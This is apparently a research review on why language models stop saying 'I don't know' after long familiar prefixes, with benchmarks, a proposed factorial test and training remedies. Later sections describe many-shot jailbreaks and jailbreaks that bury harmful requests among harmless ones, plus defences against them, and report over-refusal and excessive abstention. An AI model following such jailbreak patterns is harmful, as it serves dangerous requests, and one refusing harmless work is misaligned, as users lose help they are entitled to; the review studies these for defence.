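A long context could lead to more fabrication by making a model lean towards answering whatever the evidence, or by making it worse at using the evidence. Sainath, in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, proposes a way to separate these effects, called matched-prior subtraction. The experimenter runs the model twice. The second run uses a control prompt with the same length, format and irrelevant text, but without the content of the evidence. If S is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the alternative, then

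effect of the evidence = S(prompt with evidence) − S(control prompt).

The control score measures the model's bias in a context of that length and shape. Subtracting it leaves what the evidence contributes.

Sainath used the method on yes-or-no logic questions with three small open models, but it could also work for the commit-abstain margin. In the made-up example below, a positive score means the model answers.

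| Context | With evidence | Control | Effect of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Long, first model | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Long, second model | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that in a short context two models answer only when they have evidence, but in a long context they also answer without it. Their fabrication rates would look alike. The change is a threshold shift in the first model, which still uses the evidence fully, and discrimination loss in the second, which barely uses it.

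In Sainath's models, bias explained many errors that had looked like failures of logic. Adjusting the rule that turned scores into answers raised accuracy to 83–93% on several types of inference. The adjustment needed depended on where the evidence appeared in the context, so a single correction would not work for every long prompt.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison with short prompts, changing only the evidence and measuring how the probability of a given reply changes. They also copied the internal change produced by one piece of evidence into a run with different evidence. This restored the original behaviour in 81% of cases on average, compared with 98% when they did the same with a rule for how to respond. They found more broadly that a model can represent evidence internally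 without its reply reflecting that evidence. A long context might therefore leave the representation intact but weaken its effect on the answer.

The question about Orrelund has no supporting evidence to remove. An experimenter could instead put the same prefix before questions about famous athletes and invented ones. Raising both margins equally would indicate a threshold shift, while narrowing the gap between them would indicate discrimination loss. Finding out which component of the prefix is responsible would still require a factorial test.

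## How to measure the effect and separate its causes

An experiment on erosion needs questions that a model should decline to answer, a reliable way to tell whether it declined, and a set of prefixes to put before each question. Existing benchmarks supply the questions and the scoring, but few supply the prefixes.

### What existing benchmarks offer

AbstentionBench covers the widest range of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and used them to test 20 models. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies.

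Model size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions with 8 billion weights, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Training two models to reason step by step before answering reduced their abstention by an average of 24 percentage points. In one, the rate fell from 71% to 43% while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 75% to 80%. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer, so an experimenter should score the reasoning and the answer separately. All of these models are far behind the leading ones of December 2026.

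For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "Battle for Wagner", by recombining pieces of real ones. They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Scoring is simple because any specific information about a thing that doesn't exist is a fabrication. They tested 23 models, including six small open ones that took the full benchmark. These six fabricated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested on a subset of invented terms, the rates were 6.3% and 41.6%. The question about Tavish Orrelund has a false premise, so it is closer to the second kind of question.

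Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models about real people and things drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted the replies into aligned, hallucinated and abstained. A reply counted as aligned if it matched a description of the right subject, and a second check then looked for three specific facts. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave aligned replies 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its replies and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. Counting only aligned replies would have made the two models look equally reliable.

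None of these benchmarks varies the prefix. Some AbstentionBench datasets include a passage, and for others the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting background the model needs. A test of erosion instead adds text that the model doesn't need.

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) uses 180 conversations and, like the study by Xie and colleagues, keeps the last message fixed while varying what comes before it. Removing the earlier turns materially changed the answer in an estimated 44.7% of cases, but the study does not measure abstention.

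*ClinTraceBench* (2026) measures abstention with different amounts of context. It includes 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's records never state, so the model should always say that the information is insufficient. The table shows the percentage of these questions on which each model did so.

| Model | No records | Last visit only | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 35.5 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
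| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 89.5 | 69.8 |
| Claude Haiku | 0 | 99.4 | 90.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 20.4 | 92.6 | 74.7 |

Comparing only the first and last columns suggests that context makes models more cautious, but comparing the last two suggests the opposite. A test of erosion therefore needs a no-prefix condition and at least two prefix lengths. It also needs answerable questions, which this part of *ClinTraceBench* lacks. Without them, the fall in the last column could be either a threshold shift or a discrimination loss.

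### Measures of abstention and confidence

The basic measure is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions. False abstention is harder to measure, because the experimenter has to know whether the model could have answered. Pan and colleagues address this by rerunning the declined questions with an instruction to answer every one. If the second reply is correct, the first was probably a false abstention, although a few will be lucky guesses. In a test of erosion, this second run should have no prefix, so that the standard for what the model knows stays the same throughout.

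Scoring questions in pairs can combine the two errors into one measure. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched each task that an AI agent should carry out with a nearly identical one that it should decline, and gave credit only when the agent handled both correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines therefore scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. The paired score is a good overall measure, but it does not show which of the two errors a model tends to make.

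To find the expected calibration error (ECE), the experimenter sorts N answers into groups with similar confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m. Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also report average confidence minus average accuracy. Across 11 models, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%.

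For invented athletes, accuracy is always zero, so the calibration error is the model's average confidence in its answers. If a test mixes real and invented athletes, the error also depends on how many of each it contains. Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death to within a year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of success was 9.6%. On easy questions, the models tended to be underconfident. So if one prefix came before harder questions than another, the difference in difficulty could look like an effect of the prefix.

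AUROC measures only discrimination. It depends on how the questions rank, so it doesn't change if a prefix raises every score equally. It requires a graded score for each question, such as the commit-abstain margin. If a model doesn't reveal its internal scores, an experimenter could ask each question ten times and use the share of replies that give an answer as the score.

### Separating threshold from discrimination

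Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, can separate a threshold shift from discrimination loss using only the rates of answering. Let H be the share of answerable questions that the model answers and F the share of unanswerable ones that it answers. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Then

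d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes the two kinds of question, and a lower c means it is more willing to answer.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why one accuracy score is not enough. On a test of when to use a software tool, two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have. The two models were about equally able to tell when the tool was needed. The researchers also trained four models to act more readily without a significant change in that ability, so a model's readiness to act and its ability to tell when it should act can change independently.

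In the following made-up example, a prefix makes a model answer more questions of both kinds.

| | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| With prefix | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |

Without the prefix, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.2) is −0.84, so d′ (their difference) is 2.12 and c (minus half their sum) is −0.22. With the prefix, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.5) is 0, so d′ falls to 1.64 and c falls to −0.82. The prefix has therefore both reduced discrimination (lower d′) and shifted the threshold (lower c).

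The formulas also give the contribution of each cause. If d′ had stayed at 2.12 and the model had still answered 95% of the answerable questions, it would have answered about 32% of the unanswerable ones. By this calculation, the threshold shift accounts for 12 of the 30 extra percentage points of fabrication, and the discrimination loss for the other 18.

This division assumes that the model's readiness to answer varies as much among answerable questions as among unanswerable ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory without this assumption. In the example, if readiness varied about 2.3 times as much among the answerable questions, a threshold shift alone could produce both rows of the table. An experimenter should therefore check any apparent fall in d′ against AUROC, which requires no assumption about the shape or spread of the scores. If the spreads are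 equal, AUROC in the example falls from 0.93 to 0.88.

Very easy questions are also a problem, because if the model answers every question about famous athletes, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a standard correction, which usually adds 0.5 to the number of answers and 1 to the number of questions. But z(H) is then 2.25 for 40 answers out of 40 and 2.81 for 200 out of 200, so d′ depends on how many questions the experimenter asked. Including real but obscure athletes, whom the model knows only some of the time, keeps H below 1.

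A change in c also doesn't show what caused it. Dong and colleagues note that c reflects every bias in a reply, and in four of their models the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". After forty one-word answers about athletes, a lower c could come from a habit of answering, a copied layout or a spreading signal of recognition. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing prefixes.

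### A proposed factorial test

The design described here is a proposal. It varies three properties of the prefix and combines them in every possible way.

The first property is the prefix's content, which can be familiar (famous athletes), unfamiliar (invented athletes) or neutral (simple arithmetic, with no people or sports). Every entry begins by stating the fact needed to answer its question, for example that Ilva Brannick played badminton. The questions about invented athletes would be unanswerable without it, and the other entries also state the fact so that the three kinds differ only in subject.

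The prefix also takes one of three forms. The first is prose, in which the entries only state facts. In the second, a question and its correct answer follow each fact. The third is the same as the second, except that a quarter of the questions ask for something the model cannot know, and the reply correctly says so. For the familiar prefix, one such question might ask what Serena Williams had for breakfast on a particular day in 1998. For the neutral prefix, it might ask for a sum but leave out one of the numbers.

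Finally, the prefix is about 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens long. The longest would need roughly 2,500 entries, and a model may not know that many athletes well, so that prefix should state several facts about each person. The three properties give 27 kinds of prefix, and adding a condition with no prefix makes 28 conditions.

The same target questions follow every prefix. Each is asked in a new conversation so that earlier targets don't become part of its prefix. A third of the questions are about athletes the model knows, a third about obscure real athletes, and a third about invented ones. Using the same questions is especially important for c, because Dong and colleagues warn that its value depends on the mix of questions in a test.

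The table shows which prefixes to compare for each possible cause. The last three rows require conditions beyond the basic 28.

| Possible cause | Prefixes to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised names | Familiar and unfamiliar | Form, length and the sports mentioned |
| Earlier answers | Answered questions and prose | Content and length |
| A run of answers with no abstentions | Answered questions with and without some abstentions | Content, length and layout |
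| Length | Short and long neutral prose | Subject and form |
| Words to copy | The athletes' sports and the same athletes' countries | Names, form and length |
| Number of answers, apart from length | 25 and 2,500 answered questions, with filler before the 25 | Total length |
| Appearance of evidence | The same text with and without the heading "Search results" | Everything except the heading |

The effect of earlier answers is easiest to isolate with neutral questions, such as sums, which add no names or sports to the context. If answered sums made the model less willing to abstain on Orrelund, neither recognizing names nor copying a sport from the context could explain it. If only answered questions about famous athletes had this effect, the cause would be a combination of familiar content and earlier answers, which testing one property at a time could miss.

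The heading should be tested separately because small changes in presentation can have large effects. *RealCompanion* (2026) found that changing only the heading above some earlier messages altered how much a model used them by 10 to 14 percentage points. Any instruction about admitting ignorance should come right before the target question, so that its distance from the question stays constant.

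The experiment needs a condition with no prefix as well as one with a neutral prefix, because irrelevant text may have its own effect. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models correctly declined 95.0% of unanswerable legal questions when given random text, but only about 74% to 77% when given passages on the right topic that lacked the answer. Those models had to base their answers on the passages, so the gap may be smaller here. Still, if neutral text made a model more cautious, comparing a familiar prefix only with a neutral one would overstate how much familiar material reduces the model's willingness to say it does not know.

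### Choosing the target questions

The experimenter should choose the invented athletes beforehand and keep all of them, not just those on whom the model abstained without a prefix. Keeping only those would make abstention appear to erode even if the prefix had no effect. Suppose a model abstains on each invented athlete 80% of the time. If the experimenter keeps the names on which it abstained once and asks about them again with no prefix, the abstention rate will seem to fall from 100% to 80%.

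Some questions that look unanswerable have answers. Jung and Gonen found with a web search that 4.6% of the invented concepts they checked might exist, although removing these did not change their findings. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), Majmudar and Filatova removed an example from each of 53 language puzzles and told three leading models to abstain if too little information remained. The models rarely abstained, and they often answered correctly even when the missing example had seemed essential. They may have remembered the puzzles from training or worked out the answers from the remaining examples.

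In the test proposed here, the prefix could contain an answer. A long list of Olympic results might include one of the obscure rowers, so a program should search every prefix for the target names. The experimenter should also invent new names for each study, because future models could learn published names in training.

The kind of fact requested also matters. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects. They used 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a landmark and its country or a company and its chief executive. The correct response was always to abstain.

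The researchers suspected that some relations follow such a regular pattern inside a model that it can produce a plausible answer for any name, including one it has never seen. To measure this regularity, they used real examples of each relation. Let s be the model's internal state for a subject, such as a landmark, and o its state for the correct answer, such as the country. They fitted the rule

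ô = Ws + b,

where W and b are the same for every example of the relation and ô is the predicted state for the answer. On examples not used for the fitting, they calculated how much closer in direction ô was to o than s had been. The more this simple rule helps, the more linear the relation is.

All four models fabricated more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The linearity score was 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.92 for a star's constellation, but 0.62 for a company's chief executive. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove linearity causes fabrication. A question about a country also has fewer plausible answers than one about a chief executive, although linearity still seemed to matter after they allowed for such differences. Their prompts also asked for a single short phrase, which may have discouraged the models from abstaining.

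A test that asked only about sports could be misleading. If the model made up a sport for almost every invented athlete even without a prefix, adding one could hardly lower the abstention rate further. Also asking about each athlete's coach or birthplace, with equal numbers of each question after every prefix, would show whether the effect depends on the kind of fact.

### How many questions the test needs

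Suppose a model abstains on 60% of invented athletes without a prefix and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 50%. With the usual significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of questions needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

This formula assumes that the two conditions use different questions. Using the same names in both allows a paired comparison, which counts only the names on which the outcome changes. If the model stopped abstaining on 15% of the names and started abstaining on 5%, the abstention rate would still fall by 10 points, but about 155 names would be enough to detect the change.

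Testing whether one cause changes the effect of another takes more data than testing a single cause. For example, an experimenter might test whether familiar names have a larger effect after answered questions than after prose. Detecting a 10-point gap between those two effects takes roughly 770 questions per condition without pairing, about twice as many as detecting a 10-point effect of a single cause. Testing every possible combination would also produce some apparent effects by chance, so the experimenter should choose the main comparisons in advance.

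Repeating a question gives a better estimate for that name but doesn't show whether the result holds for other names. Similarly, if every familiar condition used the same forty athletes, the result might depend on a peculiarity of that list, such as how many of them are footballers. Each condition should therefore use many prefixes, with different athletes in different orders.

With 385 targets of each kind, the full test would take 32,340 replies and about 1.2 billion prefix tokens per model. Roig's study of simulated business documents used about 140 times as many tokens in total, so a well-funded laboratory could afford the test.

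### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

With so many replies, a model would probably have to judge which ones are abstentions. Let A be the true abstention rate, q₁ the chance that the judge recognises an abstention and q₀ the chance that it recognises an answer. The judge will then report a rate of

R = A × q₁ + (1 − A) × (1 − q₀).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this relationship to estimate the true rate:

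A = (R + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The judge in AbstentionBench recognised 83% of abstentions and, going by its other published scores, about 91% of answers. With that judge, a true fall in the abstention rate from 60% to 50% would be measured as a fall from about 53% to 46%. Correcting for the judge's errors recovers the full 10 points but not the lost precision, so the unpaired test would need about 710 questions per condition instead of 385.

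A judge whose accuracy differs between conditions is a bigger problem than one whose accuracy stays the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge, grading whether answers to biology questions were correct, scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Fiedler also found a case where applying the same correction to two models made the better one look worse.

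Prefixes could cause a similar problem by changing the style of the replies. After a prefix with forty one-word answers, a model may abstain with a plain "Unknown", which is easy for a judge to recognise. Without the prefix, it may write a paragraph about Orrelund that mentions several sports before it abstains. Suppose the true abstention rate is 60% in both conditions, but the judge recognises 95% of the short abstentions and 83% of the long ones. The prefix would then seem to raise the abstention rate by about 7 percentage points, even though it had no effect on it.

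People should therefore label a sample of replies from each condition. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 labels to narrow the uncertainty about a rate to a range of less than 10 points. Labeling that many for all 28 conditions would take about 5,600 labels. The judge should see the target question and the reply, but not the prefix. It also shouldn't see whether abstention was correct, although AbstentionBench gives its judge this information.

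The instructions for the judge must also cover mixed replies. Jung and Gonen found that 17% of the 64 abstentions they examined included a false claim about something related. A reply that denies any knowledge of Orrelund but gets a fact wrong about a real athlete should still count as an abstention, with the mistake recorded separately. A hedged guess at Orrelund's sport should not count as an abstention. For questions about sport, a program could find every reply that names one, and people could check those where the model might only be listing possibilities.

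## How models could be trained to keep abstaining in long contexts

Developers can already train a model to abstain on single questions, and they can make it less sensitive to misleading text earlier in its context. No published study seems to combine the two by training a model to keep abstaining after a long run of familiar material. Such training might cause the model to abstain on questions it can answer or to ignore text that it should use.

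### Scoring that makes guessing costly

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise its score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* lists ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for abstaining. It proposes telling the model, with each question, to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Dividing the scores that Terven and colleagues use by 1 − t gives these same values, so the model should again answer only when its chance of being right is greater than t.

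With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which does not match its own formula.) Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of naming an obscure rower's event correctly. Its expected score for answering is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should abstain. If a familiar prefix has inflated the model's estimate of that chance to 0.85, its estimated score for answering is 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = +0.4, so it answers, applying the rule correctly to a wrong estimate.

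Penalizing wrong answers during training could correct that estimate, but only if some of the training questions follow prefixes that inflate it. A model trained only on isolated questions is never penalized for this mistake. OpenAI's paper suggests auditing a model by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different confidence targets. An audit that used only isolated questions would miss the effect of a prefix, so an evaluator should repeat it with familiar material before the questions.

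Stating a target does not by itself make a model abstain often enough. Terven and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and let it reply "IDK". Without further training, it still answered 79.4% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and got 42.9% of those answers wrong, although even the lower threshold requires an error rate below 35%.

### Training on "I don't know"

Refusal-aware tuning uses examples to teach a model to abstain. A developer asks the model many questions with known answers and checks its replies. The training target is the correct answer for questions the model gets right and "I don't know" for questions it gets wrong. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on this small, chosen set of examples.

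*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of this method on Llama 3 8B. R-Tuning is the basic version, and CRaFT also removes examples that conflict with one another. The paper's own version, also called GRAIT, selects and weights the "I don't know" examples by how they would change the model's parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions that each version answered correctly and incorrectly, and the rest were abstentions. The training questions came from MMLU for the test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from TriviaQA for the test on NQ, a set of search queries.

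| Version | MMLU, right | MMLU, wrong | NQ, right | NQ, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Original, told it may say "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 25.1 | 74.9 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 27.0 | 57.6 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 | 21.9 | 38.8 |

On MMLU, GRAIT removed about five right answers for every eight wrong ones. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question has four options. But pure guessing would have produced only one right answer for every three wrong ones, so part of the loss was false abstention.

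The results on NQ are worse. R-Tuning never abstained there and made more mistakes than the original model. Compared with the original model when it was told it could say "I don't know", GRAIT made about as many mistakes and gave fewer right answers. Abstention learned on one set of questions may therefore not carry over to another, and might likewise not carry over to the same questions after a long prefix. The training examples were at most 2,048 tokens long.

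Zhu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can reduce false abstention but not eliminate it. They estimated how strongly each "I don't know" example pushed the model to abstain on questions it had failed and on questions it had answered correctly. The two effects had a correlation of 0.886, so the examples that most increased abstention on the failed questions also tended to increase it most on the questions the model had answered correctly.

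### Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose it writes two replies to a question about Tavish Orrelund, an abstention and the wrong answer "ice hockey". If only right answers score points, both replies score zero and training favours neither. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention still scores zero, training favours the abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) found that the right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the reward with a penalty for mistakes preserved it. The reward with the penalty also discourages false abstention, because a right answer still scores higher than an abstention.

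*KARL* (2026) found that a reward with a fixed penalty can lead a model to abstain far too often. The paper traces this to questions for which every sampled reply was either wrong or an abstention. Abstaining was the better choice on all of these questions, and they made up most of the cases from which the model learned about abstaining.

Developers can train models to abstain by adjusting the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. For models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for each question, making it higher when the model is less likely to know the answer. The reward also changes during training if the model abstains too much or too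 little. The researchers estimate how likely the model is to know the answer by checking its answers rather than asking how confident it is, so misplaced confidence from a familiar prefix could not inflate the estimate.

Reinforcement learning can reward an abstention only if the model produces one. Terven and colleagues compare each reply's reward with the average of the others in its group. If all eight replies about Orrelund name a sport, they get the same penalty and the model learns nothing from them. A prefix that almost always made the model answer would therefore leave few abstentions to reward. Developers might first have to fine-tune the model on examples in which a pre-written abstention follows such a prefix.

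### Changing the model or checking its answers

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with four versions of reinforcement learning, running each three times with different random seeds. The trained models answered between 27.5% and 46.3% of TriviaQA questions, far fewer than the untrained model, and got 22% to 31% of those answers wrong. But the results varied so much between seeds that the researchers could not tell which version was best.

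Their alternative was to leave the model unchanged and train a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong, to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The system shows an answer only if that probability exceeds the threshold. The baseline used the model's own confidence, adjusted to match how often it was right. On TriviaQA, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

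The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a different set of questions. It lowered the error rate from 63.6% to 43.0%, but that was still too high for the thresholds, and a system that always abstained would have scored better. The grading was somewhat harsh because it required an exact match with a reference answer. A review of 150 replies found 40 wrongly marked as errors, but correcting them did not change the main result.

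A selector might suit long contexts because it reads only the question and the proposed answer. If forty questions about athletes led the model to say that Orrelund played ice hockey, the selector could judge that claim without those questions in its input. Terven and colleagues used no long prefixes, so this use is untested. However, if the prefix contained a reliable report that Orrelund played handball, the selector might reject that correct answer because its input would not include the report.

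### Using the doubts of reasoning models

Training models to reason at length made them abstain less often on AbstentionBench, but their reasoning may still contain signs of doubt that a system could use. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five open reasoning models on mathematics problems that lacked necessary information. The models sometimes invented the missing details and sometimes kept reconsidering the problem until they ran out of space. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states could usually tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy was above 80% for most models.

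The researchers built a system that monitors these states and intervenes to encourage abstention without changing the model's weights. On one set of problems, it raised correct abstention from 16.9% to 60.9% in a small Llama-based model and from 54.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively. Like the network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on a model's commit-abstain circuit, the system uses information that the model's reply does not reflect.

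*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses only the model's written reasoning. The program counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" and stops the model when they become unusually frequent. To set the limit, it first records the highest frequency reached in the reasoning for each of a set of answerable problems. With 99 such problems, setting the limit at the 95th lowest value means that the program will wrongly interrupt an answerable problem at most 5% of the time, provided that new problems resemble the original ones.

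A long prefix could break that condition. When Rodionov and colleagues placed text from Shakespeare before a problem, Qwen3-32B wrote "maybe" and "wait" less often. If phrases about missing information also became rarer, the program would miss more unanswerable questions. Resetting the limit with a prefix in place might help, but the method guarantees only a low rate of false alarms, so it could still miss many of them. Neither method has been shown to work on questions about invented people after a long prefix.

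### What the defence against many-shot jailbreaking achieved

The closest evidence that training can make a model less sensitive to accumulated examples comes from work on safety refusals. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot jailbreaks, in which an assistant insulted the user or answered harmful questions between 8 and 65 times. Each ended with a new request and a proper reply, such as a refusal, and the model was trained only on that reply. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number puzzles solvable only by learning from examples in the prompt.

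Before this training, the loss on a harmful reply fell along the usual power law with more examples. Afterward, the loss on insults stayed flat and the loss on two of the three sets of harmful questions rose slightly, so more examples no longer helped the attack. On the third set, the loss still fell slowly, and the researchers project that the attack would begin to work at about 256 examples, four times what the model's context window could hold. The training therefore changed the power law's exponent, whereas the original study of many-shot jailbreaking found that fine-tuning only delayed the attack. Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs because they also trained on attacks that disguise the speakers with made-up labels.

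After 48 insulting exchanges, one judge rated 4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 100% of the trained model's. The trained model could still learn a new task from examples in its context, and did as well as the original when given up to 64 examples of digits labelled odd or even. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful.

The training had a side effect in long, harmless conversations. After a series of friendly exchanges, a judge comparing replies side by side preferred the original model's 52% of the time and the trained model's 23%. The researchers attributed this to style, since the trained model gave fewer explanations and lists.

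A model can evidently learn to resist one pattern in its context while still learning from others. But a jailbreak contains misbehaviour that the model can recognise and disregard. Forty correct answers about famous athletes contain no such misbehaviour, so the model would have to notice that the name Orrelund is unfamiliar. The odd-and-even task also tests only whether a model can learn a rule from its context, not whether it still uses facts stated there.

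### Abstention examples after long familiar prefixes

One untested approach is to fine-tune a model to abstain on questions about invented people that follow long runs of familiar material. If every example had that form, the model could succeed by abstaining after any long prefix or by ignoring prefixes. The training set would also need examples in which each of these shortcuts fails.

| Text before the question | Subject of the question | Reply to train |
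|---|---|---|
| None | An invented athlete | Abstain |
| Famous athletes | An invented athlete | Abstain |
| Famous athletes | A real athlete the model knows | Answer from memory |
| Famous athletes and a report about the invented one | The same invented athlete | Answer from the report |
| Unrelated contracts | A real athlete the model knows | Answer from memory |

The rows about real athletes are meant to keep the model from abstaining when it knows the answer, and the row with the report is meant to keep it from ignoring useful context. The model could still learn a shortcut, as Abdumalikov and colleagues found when T5-XL learned only to check whether a passage was on topic. The prefixes should therefore also cover chemists, cities and films, or the model might learn caution only about athletes.

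The real athletes should include obscure ones, about whom the model is right most but not all of the time, because it is most likely to abstain on questions about them even when it knows the answer. Zhu and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered most reliably. When they chose answerable questions at random instead, right answers on MMLU rose from 50.4% to 61.4%, but wrong answers also rose, from 6.9% to 20.5%. Including harder questions may therefore undo some of the gain in abstention.

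### Training for the same reply with and without the prefix

Consistency training needs no reference answers. It teaches a model to respond in the same way to different presentations of the same request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as the average of

d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)),

where x is the request, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is the model's output or internal state, and d measures how far apart two of these are. For Orrelund, τ₁ would be the question alone and τ₂ the question after the forty others. The model would learn to give its first reply in both cases.

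Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied this approach to safety refusals. They collected harmful requests that a model refused when they were direct but answered when they were disguised, for example by being placed in a long list of harmless ones. They then trained the model to give its original refusals to the disguised versions. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model answer substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful.

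Across two tests of harmless requests, the model trained to match its internal states answered 88.3%, compared with 75.5% for the one trained to match its words. But jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time against the first model, compared with 5.7% against the second. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends consistency training to attacks that use examples of a persona and to conversations with a frustrated user. Both are closer to accumulated examples, but neither tests whether a model admits that it does not know something.

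Irpan and colleagues warn that the model might learn to ignore too much. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found this problem in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four forms of consistency training to resist hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Before training, on questions they got wrong unaided, the models followed more than half of the hints, whether right or wrong. After training, they followed far fewer of both kinds, with about the same drop for each.

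The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came before the question. Matching Llama's internal states removed 82% of the harmful influence of hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the influence of hints placed after them, even when the hints were about equally persuasive to begin with. A model trained on prefixes might be similarly unprotected when a user asks the question first and pastes the document underneath.

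Gupta and colleagues tried to preserve useful hints by using training targets that took account of whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the protection. Their hints contain no evidence, so a model can tell a right hint from a wrong one only if it already has some idea of the answer. With a report that Orrelund played handball, a model can tell from the text itself that the report answers the question. It should therefore be easier to train a model to use such reports while disregarding text about unrelated athletes, though this too is untested.

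A developer should also check that the replies used as training targets abstain. Qwen3-1.7B would probably invent a sport for Orrelund even without a prefix, and consistency training would teach it to do so more reliably. Irpan and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by keeping only the requests that their models had refused when asked directly. The developer would likewise keep only the invented names on which the model abstains without a prefix, and use other methods for the rest. The selected names are suitable for training but not for measuring the effect afterwards.

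### Conversations that include abstentions

A model may infer from a prefix with no abstentions that it should always answer. One remedy is to train it on conversations in which it sometimes abstains. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a related method in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. They split mathematics and programming problems into pieces and gave a model one piece per turn, up to five. In some conversations they withheld a piece and rewarded the model for abstaining at the end. In the others they rewarded a correct solution. They lengthened the conversations only once the model did well enough on shorter ones.

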